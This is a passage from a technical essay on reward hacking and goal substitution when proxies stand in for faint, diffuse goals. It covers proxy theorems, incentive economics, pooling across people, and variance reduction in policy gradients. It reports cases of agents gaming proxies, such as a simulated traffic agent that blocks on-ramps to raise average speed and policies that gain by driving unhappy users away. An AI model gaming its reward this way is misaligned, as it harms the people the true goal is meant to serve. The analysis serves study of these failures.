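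The two-room proxy is safe only while the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. A robot that cleans the attic on six days in ten and does nothing else averages 0.6 points under both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic on five days in ten and the kitchen every day averages 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the owner's reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when a policy may choose actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. The only exception is when the true reward itself gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies of equal value lie on flat, parallel sheets. If the sheets for two rewards tilt at different angles,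 some small change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not prevent this, because small changes remain possible there too.

The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as the five feed-ranking algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If the policies do not all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But this exception is of little help in training a neural network, which involves making many small changes.

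The theorem rules out a complete guarantee but predicts little about any particular training run. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy and the true goal differ only in how they rank a policy that training would never find, such as one where a dishwashing agent happens to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can know a proxy is hackable without knowing whether the policy that training produces will do good or harm.

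The effect of optimizing a proxy depends partly on how extreme its errors can be. Suppose that the true value of a reply and the error in its score both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A reply that scores 4 then has a true value of 2 on average, and choosing replies with higher scores keeps raising the average true value. Now add a glitch that gives one reply in 10,000 an extra 20 points. Practically every reply that scores 20 gets that score because of the glitch, and the average true value of these replies is zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimizing the proxy harder goes from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values. Earlier analyses assumed that the error is unrelated to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds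 that the kind of outcome stays the same when extremes of both are rare.

When effects are spread thinly, no single decision can be very good or very bad for the true outcome. Even a proxy that only occasionally makes a large error will therefore give its highest scores to decisions that don't deserve them.

### Proxies that work near the starting policy

Developers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true outcome in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. The proxy must have a positive correlation *ρ* with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. A policy that does at least as well as the base policy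 but falls short of the best result is not reward hacking, so the definition allows the useful bias in the appointments example.

On a simulated motorway, for example, a higher average speed means shorter commutes as long as every car drives as a human would. An agent that controlled some of the cars and was trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps. This kept the motorway clear and raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

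Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how far a policy can safely move. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/*ρ*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *ρ*²) × *χ*²)].

Here *χ*² measures the new policy's distance from the base policy. For each situation and action, we take the ratio of how often it occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs under the base policy. *χ*² is the average of this ratio over what the new policy does, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.5 and a proxy gain of 0.3, the formula guarantees a true gain only while *χ*² is below 0.12. Beyond that, the true outcome may still improve.

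This suggests penalizing distance during training. The researchers tried it in several simulated tasks, with these true rewards (higher is better):

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with *χ*² penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
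| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. With the penalty, they got about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task, where the best of the other penalties got about a fifth. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the table reports the best penalty strength for each task. Picking that strength requires the true reward, which developers can't readily measure when a goal's consequences are diffuse.

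In the insulin task, small changes in individual choices added up to a large change in outcomes. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One agent's doses stayed close to the base policy's at every step but were slightly smaller, and over time the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual choices, as developers of language models usually do, therefore failed to improve on the base policy in this task. To improve on it, the penalty had to cover the situations that the choices led to.

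Later work builds on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimizing its corrected proxy can't produce a policy worse than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that it doesn't depend on the flaws of any single proxy.

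### Noise against distortion

Economists have studied the same problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be best, even when the worker does not mind risk. In its example, a builder must divide his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and careful work, which she can't. He is willing to do a reasonable amount of both without a bonus, but a bonus for punctuality would draw all his attention away from careful work. The counterpart in training is to leave a decent base policy alone when the only available signal covers the wrong part of the job.

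In related work, Baker (1992) concluded that pay based on something other than the employer's objective generally falls short of the ideal, even for risk-neutral workers. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described a performance measure by its distortion and its risk, and treated incentive design as a trade-off between them.

A small model makes the trade-off exact. A worker puts effort *a*₁ and *a*₂ into two tasks, at a personal cost of ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²). The employer gains *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ but can only observe a measure equal to *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ plus noise with variance *σ*². She pays a bonus of *b* for each point of the measure. The worker then chooses efforts *bg*₁ and *bg*₂. He also dislikes an uncertain income, which costs him ½*rb*²*σ*², where *r* is his aversion to risk. Writing *f*·*g* for *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂, the total surplus is

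*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²(*g*·*g* + *rσ*²).

The best bonus rate is therefore *b* = *f*·*g* / (*g*·*g* + *rσ*²), and it yields a surplus of (*f*·*g*)² / 2(*g*·*g* + *rσ*²).

Suppose both tasks matter equally, so *f* = (1, 1), and the ideal surplus is 1. The employer has two measures to choose from:

- A clean measure (1, 0) has no noise but ignores one task. The best bonus rate is 1, all the effort goes into the measured task, and the surplus is ½.
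- A noisy measure (1, 1) covers both tasks. The best bonus rate is 2/(2 + *rσ*²), and the surplus is also 2/(2 + *rσ*²).

The noisy measure is better while *rσ*² is below 2. The measures tie at 2, and at 8 the noisy one yields only 0.2 because the employer has to make the bonus so small.

In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) expresses the surplus as the ideal surplus multiplied by an alignment factor and a noise factor. The alignment factor is the squared cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*, which is ½ for the clean measure and 1 for the noisy one. But Budde shows that this angle can mislead when work on one task makes the other easier. In his example, only one task matters to the employer, and a measure that weights both equally has an alignment of ½ if the tasks are independent. If work on each task makes the other easier, the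 same measure can deliver three quarters of the ideal surplus before accounting for noise. For a sufficiently risk-averse worker, it outperforms a perfectly aligned measure with half the noise variance. Developers likewise can't judge a proxy only by comparing its formula with the goal, because its value depends on the behaviour it produces.

### What carries over to trained policies

The risk-aversion parameter *r* has no direct counterpart in training, because a policy is not averse to uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis. Noise still makes learning harder, because the learner has finite data.

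In the same model, suppose a learner uses *n* trials to estimate how the measure responds to each of the two efforts, with a noise variance of *v* per trial. Training then moves the policy by *b* times the estimates. The noise adds 2*v*/*n* to the average squared length of the move in the same way that it added *rσ*² before, and the rest of the algebra is unchanged. The noisy measure therefore beats the clean one when 2*v*/*n* < 2, or *n* > *v*. If *v* is a million, a learner with fewer than a million trials does better with the clean, distorted measure, and one with more does better with the noisy, faithful one.

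Training usually takes many steps, and a small bias might add up over them. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, analysed this for a company that improves a product through a long series of experiments. Each experiment tries moving a setting one notch up or down, and the company keeps the change if the result looks good enough. Because of noise it sometimes keeps a bad change, so the setting never stays at its best value but wanders around it with some variance *W*. A proxy that improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor *γ* reduces the wandering but centres it *μ* notches from the right place. In the long run, the proxy gives the better product if

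*μ*² < *W*(1 − 1/*γ*).

Suppose the company keeps every change that tests positive, and a step taken one notch from the best value changes the true metric by a thousandth of an experiment's standard error. *W* is then about 627, so the setting is typically 25 notches from the best value. A proxy with ten times the signal-to-noise ratio is worth using if its best value is within about 24 notches of the true one. With 10,000 times as many users in each experiment, *W* falls to about 6.3, and the limit on the distance between the two best values falls to 2.4 notches.

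So bias does not rule out a signal even in the long run, and the fainter the goal, the more bias is worth accepting. A bias that shrinks every measured effect by the same factor is harmless if it shrinks the noise more. But the model assumes that the proxy's best value stays a fixed distance from the true outcome's, and that the true outcome worsens smoothly between the two. It includes nothing like the blocked on-ramps. Ting and Hung also leave open how to choose the trade-off in practice. That is hard for a faint goal, because *μ* depends on the best value for the true outcome, which the experiments failed to find.

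In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They prove that if an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, an agent with limited resources will generally put less into the other aspects than the ideal policy would. They describe this as inevitable whatever the training method. But the proof compares the agent with an ideal, and the shortfall may be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each contributes value equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent gives the unmeasured quality half its proper weight, it spends 80 per cent of its effort on the measured one but achieves 95 per cent of the ideal value. If it ignores the unmeasured quality, it achieves 71 per cent. Whether either result counts as goal substitution depends on what a weaker but unbiased signal would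 have achieved with the same data.

### Why faint goals hide the substitution

The standard warning sign is a proxy score that rises while an independent measure of performance falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this sign but points out that it misses some cases. The independent measure won't fall if a policy exploits a flaw from the start, or if it raises its score without changing the quality of its work.

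When the true reward does fall, its curve is sometimes simple. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that steer a finished model's outputs towards a higher proxy score. It proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the steering gets stronger. Developers who could detect that point could stop increasing the steering there.

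When the goal is faint, developers can't see the turning point where further training starts to harm it. Suppose another month of training lowers the wellbeing of the chatbot's users by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting this takes a year and about 157,000 users per group, or 35,000 with a good baseline survey. Smaller losses near the turning point are even harder to detect, because the curve is nearly flat there. At half the distance past the peak, the loss is about a quarter as large, and detecting it takes sixteen times as many people. A rise of 0.10 standard deviations in users' ratings over the same month, by contrast, would show within days.

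Checking the proxy one decision at a time is no easier. Even a proxy that perfectly measured the effect of each of the chatbot's decisions would have a correlation of only about 0.00003 with users' wellbeing, and distinguishing it from a worthless proxy would take nearly nine billion observations.

Even a successful check covers only the behaviour that produced the data. If the developers confirm over a year that higher ratings go with greater wellbeing under the old chatbot, they have learned little about replies it never gave. To apply the distance test, they need outcomes under the new policy, which arrive a year after its release. If they retrain every month, the policy will have changed twelve times by then.

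## Aggregation: judging many decisions together

Developers can avoid proxies if they score enough decisions together on the true outcome. For example, a health programme can compare a year's hospital stays among 10,000 patients under one calling policy with those among 10,000 similar patients under another, even though it cannot tell whether one phone call kept one patient out of hospital.

### Why averaging works

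If users' wellbeing varies independently, averaging over *n* users reduces the noise to *σ*/√*n*, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a policy that raises everyone's wellbeing by 0.03*σ*. The noise is 0.1*σ* with 100 users, which hides the effect, and 0.01*σ* with 10,000 users, which is a third of the effect.

Pooling helps the thermostats even more. When all the homes delay their heating on the same days, their savings add up in a single noisy total, so the signal grows in proportion to the number of homes rather than its square root.

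Averaging cannot remove noise that the cases have in common. If *κ* is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, the variance of the average is

*σ*²[*κ* + (1 − *κ*)/*n*],

which never falls below *κσ*². Suppose *κ* is 0.001 because a recession affects everyone's mood a little. The average over a million users is then no more precise than an average over 1,000 unrelated users. Developers who compare this year's users with last year's can't fix this by surveying more people. If they instead run both policies in the same year on randomly chosen groups, the recession affects both groups equally and drops out of the difference.

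### Three ways to pool

Designers can pool decisions over time, for example by scoring one thermostat on a whole winter. This assumes that a delay does about as much good in December as in February. They can also pool decisions across people, using what the agent learned from some patients to choose calls for others. This works to the extent that people respond alike.

The third way is to assign people to whole policies at random and compare the results, as in the sample-size calculations above. A holdout, which keeps some people on the old policy after the new one is released, extends the comparison for months or years. The comparison measures *D*, the effect of the whole policy, including effects that no single decision has, but only if the trial is large enough to cross any thresholds. With Budolfson's T-shirt printer, a trial on 1 per cent of the 4,000 extra customers would bring in 40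 extra sales, too few to cross the threshold, so the policy would wrongly appear to have no effect.

### What a batch score leaves out

A batch score can rank two policies without showing which decisions caused the difference. Suppose a programme starts phoning elderly patients more often and diabetic patients less often. The first change prevents 60 hospital stays and the second causes 20. The batch score shows only the net reduction of 40 stays, so the programme keeps both changes.

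Batch scores also arrive slowly. If the programme compares two policies each quarter and keeps the better one, it gets four yes-or-no answers a year. Those can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, but a calling policy with only 20 on-off settings has about a million versions. Running more groups at once would give more comparisons, but it requires more people. A chatbot service looking for improvements of 0.001 standard deviations needs about 3.5 million users per group, even with a good baseline survey. With 10 million users, it can compare only two policies at a time, whereas training a neural network often takes thousands of updates.

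The programme can learn more from the same patients by switching each of the 20 settings on or off at random for each patient. Each setting is then on for about half the patients, so a single trial tests every setting on the full sample, as long as the settings' effects are roughly additive.

### Learning from totals

A learning algorithm can use the same idea. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), Efroni, Merlis and Mannor studied an agent that sees the situations it met and the actions it took, but only the total reward for each run. Each run gives an equation. If a day with two delays and one early start scores 7, and a day with one of each scores 4, a delay is worth 3 and an early start is worth 1. Real totals are noisy, so the algorithm uses least squares to find the values that best fit all the runs so far.

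Theorists judge such algorithms by their *regret*, which is the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Efroni and colleagues proved that regret grows with the square root of the number of runs. Quadrupling the runs doubles the total loss but halves the average loss per run, so the agent eventually learns from totals alone. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the problem. For their practical algorithm, which also has to learn how actions change the situation, doubling the number of possible situations multiplies the runs required by the bound by 16.

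*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) later cut the factor of 16 to 4, even when the rewards may change arbitrarily from run to run. Its method credits every action with the total for the whole run, including rewards that came before the action. Because an action cannot affect what has already happened, those earlier rewards add the same amount, on average, to every action available in a given situation, so they don't bias the comparison between actions. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) extends the square-root result to problems with too many situations to list, if a limited set of features describes them. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn even from a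 single "good" or "bad" label per run.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated how many runs an agent needs when it learns from a fixed set of past runs and sees only each run's total reward. With *H* decisions per run, the number grows as *H*⁴, compared with a known lower bound of *H*³ when every decision has its own score. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions per run may therefore need 1,000 times as much data. A simpler case gives the same factor. If each decision's reward has independent noise with variance 1, the total has variance *H*, so estimating the value of one decision from totals takes *H* times as many runs.

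These results assume that the total is a sum. Ren and Xie also considered a run that scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a run of 30 steps, their bound implies that an agent may need more than 268 million runs to get reliably close to the best policy, because nearly all runs score 0 and provide almost no information. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with only two steps that is easy to learn from separate scores, but learning it from totals requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward. If hospital stays fall only when a patient gets the right call, the right prescription and the right follow-up, the programme's totals will be much harder to learn from than if each action contributed separately.

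Totals are harder still to interpret when the agent can't tell which decisions they include. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options (a *bandit* problem). Each choice earns a reward after a random delay, and in each round the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive. The paper's algorithm chooses the same option many times in a row, so that most of the rewards arriving in that stretch come from that option. After trying every option this way, it drops those whose average rewards are clearly lower. It then ignores incoming rewards for a while to let late ones arrive uncounted, and repeats the process with a stricter standard.

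Without delays, regret in this problem grows roughly as the square root of the product of *m* and the number of rounds. Pike-Burke and colleagues proved that delay and mixing add only a further loss of about *m* times the average delay, which hardly grows with the number of rounds. The agent needs to know the average delay or an upper limit on it. If outcomes take a year and the agent chooses once a day among five options, the added loss is large, on the order of 1,825 days. The proof also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. If a health programme tried one script all summer and another all winter, the difference in results would mostly reflect the season.

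These theories describe how fast an agent learns when most of the noise comes from its own run. Efroni and colleagues assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the noise in the total is never much larger than the rewards themselves. With a diffuse goal, outside causes add far more noise. Regret still grows with the square root of the number of runs, but the number of runs needed also grows with the variance of the outside noise, as in the sample-size formula.

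### Pooling across people in HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. In a 90-day trial in Seattle with patients with stage 1 hypertension (mildly raised blood pressure), an algorithm decided five times a day whether to suggest a short walk to each person. Its reward was the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. According to *Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (2022), ten participants had an algorithm that pooled data across people, while 35 others had one that did not.

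Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) designed the pooled algorithm in *IntelligentPooling* because each person provided so little data. Each person had 450 decision times over ninety days, but the algorithm could use only about 23 per cent of them, or roughly 104. The rest were unusable because, for example, the person was already active or the watch had lost its connection. When the first of the ten joined, the algorithm had 107 data points from earlier participants.

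The algorithm treats each person's response as a population average plus a personal deviation, and estimates from the data how much people differ. In the simplest case, where the population average is known, a person's own data get a weight of

*k*/(*k* + *v*),

where *k* is the number of data points from that person and *v* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the differences between people. The population average gets the remaining weight. If the noise has a standard deviation 20 times that of the differences, *v* is 400, so even after 104 data points a person's own record counts for only 21 per cent.

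Before the trial, Tomkins and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users based on an earlier version of HeartSteps. In one test, the users belonged to two hidden groups. A walking suggestion was the best message in 75 per cent of situations for one group and 25 per cent for the other. In the remaining situations, a short reminder to sit less was better. The table shows how often each algorithm sent the walking suggestion.

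| Algorithm | Group that should usually get it | Group that should seldom get it |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 49% | 46% |
| A separate policy for each person | 65% | 49% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |

The single policy treated the two groups almost alike, and the separate policies learned slowly. IntelligentPooling distinguished the groups best, though imperfectly. The experimenters kept the chance of a walking suggestion between 10 and 80 per cent, so a perfect learner would have scored about 63 and 28 per cent. Across the simulations, the researchers report that IntelligentPooling had 26 per cent lower regret than the best existing method.

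The live results are weaker evidence. The ten participants received about one suggestion every five days. Their average log step count was 4.47 after a suggestion and 3.65 otherwise, which would mean more than twice as many steps if these are natural logarithms. But the algorithm chose when to send suggestions, and it may have chosen times when people would have walked more anyway. Tomkins and colleagues present the pilot as evidence that the method is feasible and do not claim that it improves health. The algorithm also never trained on blood pressure. Pooling made it possible to learn from about a hundred data points per person only because the reward was an intermediate target that responded within half an hour.

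### Choosing as if for everyone

An agent can also aggregate when it makes a decision, by considering what would happen if it did the same in every similar case. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, because Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), calls the document a crucial part of training.

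Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Of 1,000 users who ask it, a few might intend harm, but most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some other requests even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Some requests are fine to fulfill even if most of the people making them have bad intentions, because the answers could do little harm.

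Simple arithmetic gives such thresholds. Suppose an answer brings a benefit *b* to each honest user and lets each malicious user do harm *h*. If a share *p* of users is malicious, answering does more good than harm when

(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*.

The break-even share is about one in 1,000 when the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, and about one in a million when the harm is a million times the benefit.

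The same inequality applies to a single message from an unknown sender, so imagining a crowd does not change the answer in simple cases. It mainly helps an agent avoid fixating on one kind of sender. Imagining a crowd does change the answer when effects combine. Anthropic mentions users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, which a policy covering all the pieces can catch. The constitution also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, even though the effect of any one nudge is diffuse.

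This exercise neither needs nor produces outcome data, so the agent has to guess who sends a message and what each sender will do with the reply. If it guesses wrong, it makes the same mistake in every such conversation. The exercise also doesn't settle how to weigh different people's interests. Among 1,000 users who have quarrelled with their sisters, most might benefit from being asked what their sister meant, while a few with abusive sisters might be worse off. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how vulnerable the people involved are, not just which reply has the best average result.

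### When the average stands for another goal

Averages of measured outcomes can hide the same problem. Suppose that a new chatbot policy raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations for 90 per cent of users and lowers it by 0.15 for the 10 per cent who were worst off to begin with. The average change is

0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.03.

A developer who trains on the average will adopt this policy. If the stated goal includes protecting the worst-off users, this is goal substitution, because the average then fails the best-policy test. A larger batch only makes the developer more confident in the wrong policy. If the developer wants the highest average regardless of who gains or loses, the signal is correct and the objection is to the goal.

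An average can also rise because people leave. Suppose 90 per cent of users rate their wellbeing at 7 out of 10 and the rest at 3, for an average of 6.6. If a new policy drives away half of the unhappy users, the average among those who remain rises to about 6.8, although nobody is happier. This fails the direction test, since training will favour replies that make unhappy users leave. The next batch will also contain fewer of these users, so the policy will look better still. To avoid this, developers have to survey everyone they assigned to each policy, including those who stopped using the service.

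A short measurement window causes a similar error by leaving out late effects. If a HeartSteps suggestion persuades someone to take her evening walk at five instead of six, the 30-minute reward rises even though she walks no further that day. Harm can also take time to appear. Tomkins and colleagues simulated users who tired of the messages, so that suggestions became harmful in the seventh week, which a six-week trial would have missed. By the tenth week, an algorithm that pooled everyone's data and ignored change over time still sent suggestions to the last users to join 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a version of IntelligentPooling that allowed for such change.

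Finally, a policy may affect people outside the group that receives it. Suppose two groups of patients share the same nurses, and a new policy moves 100 calls from the second group to the first. If every ten calls prevent one hospital stay, the first group has ten fewer stays and the second has ten more. Comparing the groups suggests a benefit of 20 stays, but the true benefit is zero. Spillovers can also hide a benefit, for instance if a new feed algorithm leads its users to write calmer posts, which improve what the control group reads.

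### What the remedies cost

Developers can protect the worst-off users by giving them more weight in the average. In the chatbot example, the policy looks harmful once each of these users counts more than three times as much as the others. Developers can also set a floor, rejecting any policy that makes a particular group worse off by more than a set amount. To handle spillovers between patients, the programme can use *cluster randomization*, assigning whole clinics with their own nurses to each policy. The table shows how many people each policy then needs for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, without a baseline survey.

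| What the trial has to detect | People per policy |
|---|---|
| An average gain of 0.03 | 17,400 |
| The net harm in the example, with the worst-off tenth counting five times | 59,000 |
| A loss of 0.03 in a group known in advance, making up a tenth of users | 174,000 |
| A loss of 0.03 in any of 20 equal groups | 664,000 |
| An average gain of 0.03, assigning whole clinics of 1,000 patients | 191,000 |

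Large harms to a known group can be detected with relatively few people. The loss of 0.15 in the example would show up with about 700 of the worst-off users under each policy, and a trial of 17,400 people per policy already includes 1,740 of them, so the developers only have to check that group's results. Small losses require a larger trial because only a tenth of the sample belongs to the group. Checking 20 groups requires even more people, partly because each group is smaller and partly because running 20 tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test has to meet a stricter standard.

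Cluster randomization needs more patients because those at the same clinic share doctors, neighbourhoods and local outbreaks of flu. The table assumes a correlation of 0.01 between patients at the same clinic. With 1,000 patients per clinic, this multiplies the required sample by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so each policy needs about 191 clinics. Adding patients to each clinic does not average out the noise they share, so the trial needs at least 174 clinics per policy however large the clinics are. If a policy's effects spread through a whole country, the clusters have to be countries. This might happen with a feed algorithm if journalists and politicians adapt to it. With the same correlation, a trial of two policies would need at least 348 countries, which is more than exist.

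## Variance reduction: removing noise from the signal

When larger batches are impractical, variance reduction makes better use of the available data. Some techniques reduce noise without changing the goal, but several popular ones do it by changing what the agent learns to pursue. Both kinds make the training curve look smoother, so a smoother curve doesn't show whether the goal has changed.

### Where the noise comes from

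Many agents, including most language models trained by reinforcement learning, follow a *policy gradient*. After each decision, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters by a small multiple of

*g* = *R* × ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*).

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the return that followed, and ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*) points in the direction that raises the probability of that action fastest. When returns are positive, every action the agent tries gets a push, but actions with higher returns get a bigger one. Averaged over the policy's choices, *g* equals the gradient of the expected return, as Davis and Recht (2025) explain in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

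The noise enters through *R*, which includes the effects of everything else that happened. Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to take the user's side or to ask what her sister meant. On a 100-point scale, wellbeing a year later averages 70 after the first reply and 71 after the second, with a standard deviation of 10 from other causes. (A real reply would have a far smaller effect.) If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of asking, ∇log *π* is +½ when the chatbot asks and −½ when it takes her side. The average update is

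½ × (½ × 71) − ½ × (½ × 70) = 0.25,

which correctly favours asking. But single updates are typically near +35 or −35, depending on which reply the chatbot happened to try, and their standard deviation is 35.6. The average update does not exceed its own standard error until the chatbot has had about 20,300 conversations.

Most of this noise comes from the 70 points common to both replies. If the algorithm subtracts 70.5 from every return, the average update is still 0.25, but the standard deviation falls to 5 and the number of conversations needed falls from 20,300 to 400.

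The number subtracted is a *baseline*. A baseline *b* that does not depend on the action never changes the average update, because

Σ *π*(*a* | *s*) × *b* ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*) = *b* Σ ∇*π*(*a* | *s*) = *b* ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all the actions. The first step uses the fact that ∇log *π* is ∇*π* divided by *π*, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1. A poor baseline therefore leaves more noise but introduces no bias. If *b* depends on the action, it cannot move outside the sum and the proof fails. Subtracting 70 after one reply and 71 after the other, for example, would remove the effect that the chatbot needs to learn.

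A baseline can use any information that the action doesn't influence, including later events. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) studied systems driven by outside inputs, such as the jobs that arrive in a computer network. A baseline that used only the current state left a lot of variance. Adding the sequence of inputs to the baseline introduced no bias, made training more stable and led to better policies. For the thermostat, the baseline could use the whole winter's weather, since the heating doesn't affect the weather.

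In the chatbot example, adding each person's earlier survey to the baseline would reduce the number of conversations needed from 400 to about 90, if the survey's correlation with the outcome is again 0.88.

The baseline for a language model often comes from its own answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the common method described earlier, subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. That average includes the reward of the answer being scored, so it depends slightly on the action. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. With four answers, the expected update is three quarters as large. But the method needs a reward for every answer, and a user who has quarrelled with her sister receives only one reply, so nobody can observe how she would have fared after the other three.

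### Adjusting for what was known beforehand

The baseline surveys discussed earlier apply the same idea to whole policies. A standard way to use them is *CUPED*, short for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data. If *Y* is a user's wellbeing at the end of a trial and *X* her wellbeing before it, CUPED replaces *Y* with

*Y* − *c*(*X* − *X̄*),

where *X̄* is the average of *X* over everyone in the trial. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected *X*, so the adjustment does not change the expected difference between them. *X* is here a *control variate*, a quantity that varies along with the outcome and that the experimenter can subtract without bias. *Zero to Hero* (2021) points out that any added term works as long as it averages zero.

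The adjusted outcome has a variance of

var(*Y*) + *c*² var(*X*) − 2*c* cov(*X*, *Y*).

This is smallest when *c* = cov(*X*, *Y*)/var(*X*), where it equals (1 − *ρ*²) var(*Y*), the formula used earlier for baseline surveys. With a correlation of 0.7, 51 per cent of the variance remains, so a trial to detect an effect of 0.03 needs about 8,900 people per group instead of 17,400. With a correlation of 0.9, 19 per cent remains and the trial needs about 3,300 per group. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.95 nearly halves that number.

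Many diffuse outcomes are harder to predict. For example, most patients spend no time in hospital in a given year. If last year's stays have a correlation of 0.3 with this year's, the adjustment reduces the required sample size by only 9 per cent, and it does not reduce noise for new patients with no records.

The method relies on the assignment being independent of data from before the treatment, as *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) explains. Suppose the developers forgot the first survey and instead adjust for one taken a month into the trial, which also has a correlation of 0.88 with the final score. By then the new policy has raised wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations, and the final gain will be 0.03. With *c* = 0.88, the adjusted estimate is 0.03 − 0.88 × 0.02, or about 0.012. A bigger trial would make this estimate more precise but would not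 remove the bias. *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024) warns that lower variance does not always make a test more sensitive. Here the noise falls to 47 per cent of its original size but the estimated effect falls to 41 per cent, so the test is slightly less sensitive than it would be without adjustment.

Simulators allow a more powerful comparison because the experimenter can run the simulation twice with the same weather and power-plant failures, changing only the policy. This method is called *common random numbers*. If the two outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*), compared with 2*σ*² for independent runs. A correlation of 0.999 cuts the number of runs needed a thousandfold. If the simulated weather and plants are otherwise identical, a single pair of runs can reveal the 0.2 kilograms that one house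 saves by delaying its heating, whereas a real experiment would take about a trillion years.

The programmers have to make sure both runs use the same random numbers for the same events. If the delay makes the simulation draw one extra random number, all the later weather may differ and the benefit disappears. Errors in the simulator also carry over into the answer. If the simulated grid always burns gas to meet extra demand but the real one sometimes has spare wind power, every pair of runs contains the same error.

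### Discounting the future

Discounting reduces variance by changing the return itself. It multiplies a reward *t* steps away by *γ*^*t*, where *γ* is slightly below 1, so distant rewards add less noise but also count for less in the goal. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a benefit one year away keeps 28 per cent of its weight and a benefit three years away keeps about 2 per cent. For a chatbot trained this way, a benefit today would outweigh a harm up to 44 times as large three years later.

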